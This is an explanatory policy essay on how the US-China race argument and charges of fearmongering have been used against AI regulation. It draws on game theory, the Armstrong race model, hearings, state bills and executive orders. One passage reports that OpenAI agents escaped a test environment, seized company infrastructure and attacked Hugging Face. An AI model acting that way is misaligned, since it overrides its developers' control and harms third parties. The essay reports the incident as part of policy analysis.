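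The United States has disarmed unilaterally at least once. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because their effects were unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous program to make them. So the first premise was true, but the decision was still defensible because the fourth premise was false. A country with a nuclear deterrent lost little by giving up weapons that it could hardly use.

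### Abiri's three assumptions

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight does, so governments should win first and regulate later. He divides the argument differently, into three underlying assumptions.

| Abiri's name | What it asserts | Closest premise above |
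|---|---|---|
| Durable lead | A burst of deregulated speed can create a long-lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly close | None |
| Low drag | Rules impose costs or delays large enough to matter in the race | Second and third |
| Net strategic benefit | Reaching the frontier first brings more security than lightly governed deployment takes away | Fourth |

The name "low drag" is confusing because the assumption is that rules cause a lot of drag. It makes sense only as a description of the world after deregulation. Abiri calls the third assumption both "net security benefit" and "net strategic benefit", apparently meaning the same thing. He accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would help win it, so none of the three assumptions is about whether China would restrain itself.

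Abiri disputes that a lead would last, citing the rapid narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2024, cheaper training, open publication and the movement of researchers between employers. But a defender of the argument doesn't have to believe that the lead will last. A country that is slightly ahead has a reason to keep competing even if no country can get far ahead. A short lead could also be enough if something decisive happened during it, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves very quickly. Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

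His evidence also helps the other side with the third premise. Fast copying makes a lead less valuable, but also easier to lose. If American companies are only months ahead, a delay of a few months could erase their whole lead.

His case against the drag assumption relies mostly on other industries. Britain's "regulatory sandbox", which lets financial companies test products under supervision, cut the average time to authorization by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the regulator charge fees. California's rules on vehicle emissions encouraged the development of electric cars. But the first two examples compare good regulation with worse regulation, while the China argument is about regulation compared with none. A review of 9.9 months is fast for a new drug, but it is longer than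 the lead of six to nine months that David Sacks claimed for the United States in June 2026.

Abiri mentions one AI case that counts against his argument. He reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, which he cites to show that China regulates too. He also says that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Together, these facts support his more modest conclusion that a rule's design matters more than its existence. He accepts that bad rules do harm, and cites American banking reforms that cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

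On the last assumption, he argues that deregulation makes a country less safe over every period, at first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody controls. He differs most from Bessent and Hegseth here, because he thinks the race itself is the main threat to security, so the burden of a rule matters much less to him.

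### When is racing the best choice?

Game theory can make this disagreement more precise. Suppose the United States and China can each race or restrain themselves, and each outcome has an invented score. If one country races alone, it gets 40 points and the other gets 0. If both restrain themselves, each gets 30. If both race, each gets 10, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. The American score comes first in each box.

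| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| US races | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

The United States does better by racing whether China restrains itself (40 instead of 30) or races (10 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 10 each, although they could have had 30 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

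Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe in which each country loses 200 points, whoever causes it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do, so each country loses an average of 20 points in the first case and 24 in the second.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 30, 30 | −20, 20 |
| US races | 20, −20 | −14, −14 |

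If China races, racing is still better for the United States (−14 instead of −20). But if China restrains itself, the United States now does better by restraining itself too (30 instead of 20). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each would leave to chase a hare if he thought the others were about to leave.

The first game becomes the second if countries believe that one which races alone and wins still runs a substantial risk of destroying what it has won. With these scores, the change comes when that risk reaches 5%, because the expected loss from a catastrophe then cancels the 10 extra points from racing alone. Bessent seems to reject this kind of belief. On September 15, a member of the House suggested to him that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence first. Bessent answered that it matters greatly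 whether good or bad people control the technology, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. But if nobody could control a superintelligence, winning would be no better than losing.

Yet Bessent's "because the Chinese won't pause" makes more sense in the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States should race even if China would pause, so China's intentions are irrelevant. In a stag hunt, the United States should pause if it thinks China is likely enough to do the same, which with the scores above means a chance greater than 37.5%.

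In a stag hunt, racing is still the best choice if China certainly won't stop, so the disarmament argument can still hold. But talks and inspections become much more useful, since each side wants to cooperate and mainly needs reassurance about the other. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Asia Research Institute, bases its hopes for cooperation on this kind of self-interest. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, replied to Bessent that it would be foolish not to test whether China was open to talks. Bessent discussed AI with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, later that month. In Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, he describes plans for a channel to deal with AI incidents and to help the two sides agree on the greatest dangers, including uncontrolled agents.

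The most worried advocates believe the two countries are in a third game. Suppose a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 16% instead of 12%. If both race, each gets −22, which is worse than the −20 a country gets by restraining itself while the other races. Restraint is then America's best choice whatever China does. This is true only if American racing adds a lot of danger even when China is already racing, which is plausible if America is ahead and China mostly copies it, but less so if the two are working independently at the same level.

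### A race in which safety costs speed

Countries and companies can also choose how careful to be, which a game with two options leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

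A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or its rivals', so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also accepts a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

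With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero. A smaller μ raises the risk, because teams of similar capability can win by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions. An opponent of disclosure rules could cite this finding, although the rules in force mostly concern safety practices, and companies already advertise how capable their models are. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

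If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team wins and sets its safety level at its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. A bigger lead allows more caution, which supports the case for protecting the American lead.

The model does not include regulation, but its rules can be used to work out a law's effects. If a law required a safety level of 0.5 from the leader alone, the second team would win by choosing a level just below 0.2, and the risk of disaster would rise to slightly over 80%. If the same law bound both teams, the leader could raise its safety level to almost 0.8 and still win, which would cut the risk to about 20%. A law that required 0.3 or less from the leader would have no effect.

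In this model, the disarmament argument is therefore right about a moderately strict law that binds only the leader. If a very strict law requires a safety level of 0.8 from the leader alone, the second team can win with a level just under 0.5. The leader still loses, but the risk of disaster falls to about 50%, lower than with no law, because the rival no longer has to take such large risks to get ahead.

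Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins amounts to an enmity of about 1, the highest and most dangerous value in the model. Describing defeat this way gives both sides a reason to be less careful. Some people's enmity may be higher than 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. Such officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

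The model assumes that precautions always slow development, which Abiri denies, and that the race has one winner and a clear finish. If several companies can share a market for years, a company loses much less when it comes second or when a safety rule slows it down.

### How far does the comparison with weapons go?

Unlike a nuclear warhead, an AI model is a civilian product, which companies sell to hundreds of millions of people. Governments regulate other products, such as cars and medicines, without anyone calling it disarmament. Rivals can also learn from an AI model by asking it questions, which they can't do with a warhead. The Straits Times reported that on the day Bessent spoke, US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models.

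Defenders of the comparison can answer that a country gives up more by restraining AI because the technology also has commercial uses. A country that slows its AI companies loses income and medical research as well as military strength. It also has no separate stock of military AI to fall back on. Matheny told the Senate that commercial companies, often outside the national security system, were driving the technology. The Washington Free Beacon notes that frontier models are best at working with code, which makes them useful for attacking and defending computer networks. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. A rule for chatbots can therefore affect national defense even if it wasn't meant to.

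The comparison is also weak because a safety rule usually lets the developer keep its model. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and nobody thought it had disarmed. Matheny took a similar position in 2023. He opposed a pause but wanted licenses, partly to stop powerful models from reaching America's competitors.

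But a rule can take a model out of use, as happened in June 2026 when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried the government. While it lasted, the suspension came close to what opponents of regulation mean by unilateral disarmament. An understaffed licensing office could have the same effect by delaying licenses, even if it never refused one. These risks are a good reason to give regulators deadlines and enough money, and to look closely at any power to block a release.

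The comparison is weakest where an AI system can harm its owner. Warheads sometimes have accidents, but they do not pursue goals. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, they took over some of the company's own infrastructure before they attacked Hugging Face. Mittal recounts in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that OpenAI then paused model testing for two weeks and slowed its frontier development. Mittal opposes a pause and thinks it would benefit China, but his example shows that poor safety can also slow a company down. A developer's own work can also harm it if the work is stolen. Matheny thought in 2023 that any AI models used to make new cyber or biological weapons would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

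One reply is that a country needs a lead to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to do more safety work at the critical moment. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would neither attack first nor reject American terms. They say he also assumes that a government that had won by hurrying would then choose to slow down. Under his plan, someone must decide in advance when to use the lead and for what, and opponents of regulation rarely say who that would be.

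Another reply is that companies do not need a law to stop them from harming themselves. OpenAI slowed down after the July incident without waiting for Congress. This self-interest is real, but it covers only the damage a company expects to suffer itself, and Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its tests.

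## How have the two framings been used against particular laws?

The China argument is strongest against pauses, but opponents of regulation have also used it against reporting duties, technical standards and even a voluntary scheme that Trump approved 12 days later. They also use it to support preemption, in which a federal act overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Federal officials often made the charge of fearmongering in 2025, but it became awkward in the spring of 2026, when an AI model alarmed some of them too.

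### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee began a series of six hearings called "Oversight of AI". At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Several senators supported a federal AI agency that day, including three Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

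Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings to find out what the witnesses and senators took for granted. She sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes, working with passages of one to six lines, and wrote memos about the assumptions she noticed. She found three that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were promoting the country's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

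Her examples of AI nationalism include several different ideas. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI to strengthen democracy and open markets, since China insisted that its AI reinforce Communist Party values. Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's "state-driven" style of regulation. He was arguing that heavy regulation is un-American, not that it helps China. William Dally of Nvidia came closest to the disarmament argument when he asked senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".

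Leach concludes that these beliefs help the industry rule out strict regulation. Her method can show that the beliefs were present, but not that they changed anyone's mind, and she doesn't report how often each one came up. Some senators who voiced them wanted strict rules anyway. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said he didn't think a pause would happen, but in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley published a plan to license the most powerful models. Leach also overstates the industry's dominance. She writes that its representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her list has 21 witnesses, and she classifies only eight of them purely as current members of the technology industry. Five more had a partial or past connection to it.

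### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than any Congress had voted on. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, but the attorney general could have sued them for breaking the rules.

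Opponents made both arguments. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by "delusional think-tanks." Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security and American competitiveness. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

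Wiener replied that leaving the state would not help companies, because the law would apply to any company that did business there. He also pointed out that the large AI companies had already promised to test their models for the same dangers. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. In his veto message he also rejected versions of both arguments, disagreeing with people who thought there was no problem to solve and with those who thought California should stay out of matters that affected national security.

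At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration". In fact, both houses of the legislature had passed it by wide margins. The comparison with a motor vehicle department also makes SB 1047 sound like a licensing law, but the bill would not have required anyone to get a license.

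### Vance in Paris, Altman in Washington

The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and brought the two arguments into federal policy. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Nelson's *Three Fallacies*, he also warned other countries, particularly in the European Union, against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors.

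Vance also brought up authoritarian countries, but mainly as a danger to America's allies. He said such regimes had used AI to spy on people and strengthen their armed forces (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*), and he warned other governments against depending on their technology. This supports buying American AI and guarding it from theft, but it supports leaving American AI unregulated only if rules would also make it worse or less popular abroad. Vance refused to sign the summit's closing statement (Deseret News, 2025), a nonbinding document that about 60 countries, including China, had endorsed.

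Cruz applied the China argument even more broadly. He opened the May hearing, which he had titled "Winning the AI Race", by saying that America had to beat China. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows that he then attacked risk assessments, government guidance on best practices and technical standards, as well as licensing. He said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and that the country could not let regulation hold back innovation, "even the supposedly benign kind".

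Most of the industry witnesses disagreed with him about standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to set them. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft all said yes. Intrator said standards give companies a common vocabulary that helps them move faster. If he is right, the China argument supports adopting standards.

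Altman was less enthusiastic, saying "I don't think we need it" but "It can be helpful." When Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to require "prior approval" from the government, Altman said "disastrous". Lima-Strong's introduction to the transcript gives the impression that Altman was rejecting any requirement for developers to vet their own systems, and thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, reasonably asked whether OpenAI planned to stop vetting its own. But Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman later said that self-regulation was not enough.

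It was still a reversal, since the agency Altman had proposed in 2023 would have approved or refused licenses for powerful models. He said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". When he explained to Cruz why prior approval would be so bad, he talked mostly about access to training data, chips and infrastructure, which a safety test does not restrict. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, points out that the senators' focus had changed too, from safety and regulation in 2023 to winning the race in 2025.

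### The moratorium and two state laws

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was part of a large tax and spending bill. It allowed some general laws that treated AI like other technologies but contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states.

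Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in the race with China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors, who wanted to keep their power to protect residents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version on June 29, but Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz complained that many people hated it, including China.

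Opposition to preemption was weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail. At the end of the year, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but could not get enough backing.

Meanwhile, California and New York passed laws on frontier models. A working group Newsom set up after his veto recommended more transparency, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on its report. He left out the yearly audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models, so the law mostly requires disclosure. Companies can set their own safety standards but must publish and follow them.

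Opponents used the China argument against this milder bill too. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European commitments in place of California's own rules, and asked him to imagine the Space Race if regulations had burdened the state's aerospace industry. Newsom signed the bill in September. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic, which had supported the bill, of using fear to capture the regulators.

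The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that such laws would give China a chance to win the AI race. It announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after legislators agreed to bring most of it into line with California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

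| Bill | Does it forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe? | Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes | 72 hours | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | No | 15 days | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed | Yes | 72 hours | Replaced by the version below |
| RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul | No | 72 hours | Signed, December 2025 |

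Opponents kept making the same China argument even as the bills became much weaker, though publishing a safety plan hardly slows a developer down. They could respond that many small duties add up, especially if 50 states each impose their own. That became the administration's main argument.

### One rulebook

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries" for supremacy in AI and calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also accuses states of forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. Its main example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, not a law about catastrophic risks.

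The order works indirectly because a president can't cancel a state law by decree. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

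At the signing, Trump said that there was "only going to be one winner" and that companies could not succeed if they needed approvals from 50 states (ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025)). He said China had one place to go for approval. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to get approval for anything. The comparison also suggests a stricter policy than the one Trump was supporting, since China's single source of approval can refuse. Trump acknowledged this, saying, "Frankly, you can have disapproval too, but it's one source" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*).

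This is an argument about which government should make the rules. It is compatible with a single federal agency that licenses every frontier model, which Altman wanted in 2023, and with no rules at all. A strong enough federal law could lead someone who worries about AI to support preemption and someone who wants fewer rules to oppose it.

How much a patchwork of state laws slows companies depends on whether the laws conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a good example from Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. Schruers added that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small businesses. But the frontier laws of California and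 New York apply mainly to very large developers, and Hochul's changes made the two laws similar. A company can obey both by following whichever requirement is stricter.

The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The larger figure overstates the patchwork about ninefold, because bills that fail impose no duties. Sacks cited more than 1,000 pending bills at the December signing.

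### The White House and state bills in 2026

The administration also tried to stop bills before they passed. One was Utah's HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. Developers of popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have had to publish plans to protect children.

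The bill cleared a House committee with no votes against it. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill ‘Unfixable’* (2026). Platformer mentions similar pressure on Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety and transparency bills.

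HB 286 was close to the disclosure standard that the December order had asked a federal agency to consider, so "unfixable" is a strange word for it. The word makes more sense if the White House objected to any state acting at all. The order had also said that the president's proposal to Congress should spare state laws on child safety, but the child protection plans in HB 286 didn't save it.

In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and in December he said he would introduce the bill again. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he complains that Congress hasn't done so and thinks states can test different approaches in the meantime.

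### Why Mythos changed the administration's position

In 2025 several senior officials treated fear of AI as the problem. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Talking this way became harder after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software that banks and the government relied on.

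That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives, according to Binkley and O'Brien (2026) in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to the model, citing security, while the National Security Agency used the model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. OpenAI then announced its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the two releases reshaped the administration's approach.

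Officials could change their minds without accepting the whole case for AI safety. A model that can break into computers is a familiar kind of national security problem, and a rival could soon have such a model too. The government could also run the model and see what it found instead of trusting a forecast, so people who had dismissed predictions about superintelligence could take Mythos seriously without contradicting themselves. Officials also had political reasons to change course. Platformer notes that the public backlash against data centers had put the administration at odds with its own voters.

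The administration drafted an order that invited developers to give the government early access to powerful models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the ceremony a few hours before. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

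The China argument was now blocking a voluntary scheme. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds that, according to some of its sources, several technology executives had been unable to attend the ceremony. So China may not have been the only reason for the delay, or even the main one.

The draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the version Trump signed on June 2 allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The change responded to a real concern, since 90 days is between a third and a half of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks claimed a week later. But the order concerns the release of models, and developers could have kept training new ones during the review.

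### How far was it a reversal?

The June order creates a process that officials had mocked a year earlier. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who share a covered model can then help choose the partners who will see it first. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

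Platformer compares the new approach to President Biden's, which Trump abolished on his first day back in office. Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. It covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. Trump's order is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities. But it goes further than Biden's reporting requirement in one respect, because officials request access to the model itself so they don't have to rely on a company's own tests.

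The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also does not suggest that the administration had been wrong. It opens by attributing America's lead to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but it does not change the government's other powers, and later that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models.

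The administration largely reversed its position on whether the government should examine models before release, but moved only slightly on whether it should regulate AI. Vance's language also changed. In Paris he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but in May 2026 he said that the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation". Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who once advised a Senate committee, attributed the hesitation over the order to competing factions in the administration. That would also explain why the change did not last. By September, Trump was again dismissing calls for stronger guardrails.

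### Where preemption stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI laws in general. The administration has published a legislative framework, and the Federal Trade Commission has asked for comments on a proposed statement that would treat some state laws as preempted if they conflict with federal rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each of these steps, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state laws. No court has settled the question. Federal pressure can still change a state's law without preempting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

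Proposals in Congress have moved away from the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in return for blocking state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By the administration's reasoning, the freeze should help America compete by giving companies one rulebook. But the audits would have demanded more of frontier developers than anything in SB 53.

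Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state protections. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

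Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from giving AI developers new duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and HB 286 deal mainly with transparency and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the people who use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

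On November 19, after Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed turning the bill's preemption clause into a floor. A federal floor overrides weaker state laws but allows stricter ones, which a federal ceiling would prevent. Under a floor, California could keep SB 53 if it protected people better than the federal law, and New York could pass an even stricter law.

This would deny the industry most of what it wanted. Companies would gain a national minimum but might still face different rules in different states, so the argument about patchworks and China would apply to Trahan's version almost as well as to having no federal law. Butler prefers this approach and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte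 has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She also wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, which no state law described here covers.

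## How do advocates of slower AI use fear and China in their own case?

People who want AI to slow down also try to alarm the public, usually because they are alarmed themselves. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the Center for AI Safety organized, is one 22-word sentence with no probability or policy in it. People who disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and what to do about it could therefore all sign, and so many eminent names made the worry harder to dismiss as fringe. But signing committed nobody to anything, and the company heads who signed kept building AI. The statement also contains no evidence, so it gives a reader who doubts the danger no reason to believe in it except the signers' reputations.

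Probabilities sound more exact, and they let readers compare AI with risks that governments already regulate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, writes that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization. He says a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed like that about it.

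Estimates of AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgment, while an engineer's estimate for a bridge rests on measurements and the record of other bridges. In *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy writer Aditya Sinha objects that one widely used figure, 15%, is only the median answer to a survey. He also compares the argument to Pascal's wager, since a large enough loss justifies any pause, and the people who want the pause also say how large the loss is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. It does, but a forecaster can include a guess about what they will do. Soares's comparison withstands some of this criticism, since a city would also close a bridge whose safety nobody could estimate.

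Advocates use nuclear history both to frighten and to reassure. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Hyams finds hope in what the United States did after the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949. He points out that it did not give away fission technology or pay private companies to race, and credits it with leading a great international collaboration instead. His account is too kind, because the United States also built the hydrogen bomb and about 30,000 warheads before any treaty limited its missiles. The eventual treaties covered what each side could check. Sinha notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance than tests in the atmosphere.

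The comparison can also work against advocates, because someone who has just heard that AI is like a nuclear weapon is more likely to think of a slowdown as disarmament.

A researcher who resigns in protest has seen the work and given up a good job to warn about it. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Such a sacrifice is good evidence that the person is sincere, but weaker evidence of danger, because colleagues who saw the same work often stay.

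### The petition, Sanders and Coxon

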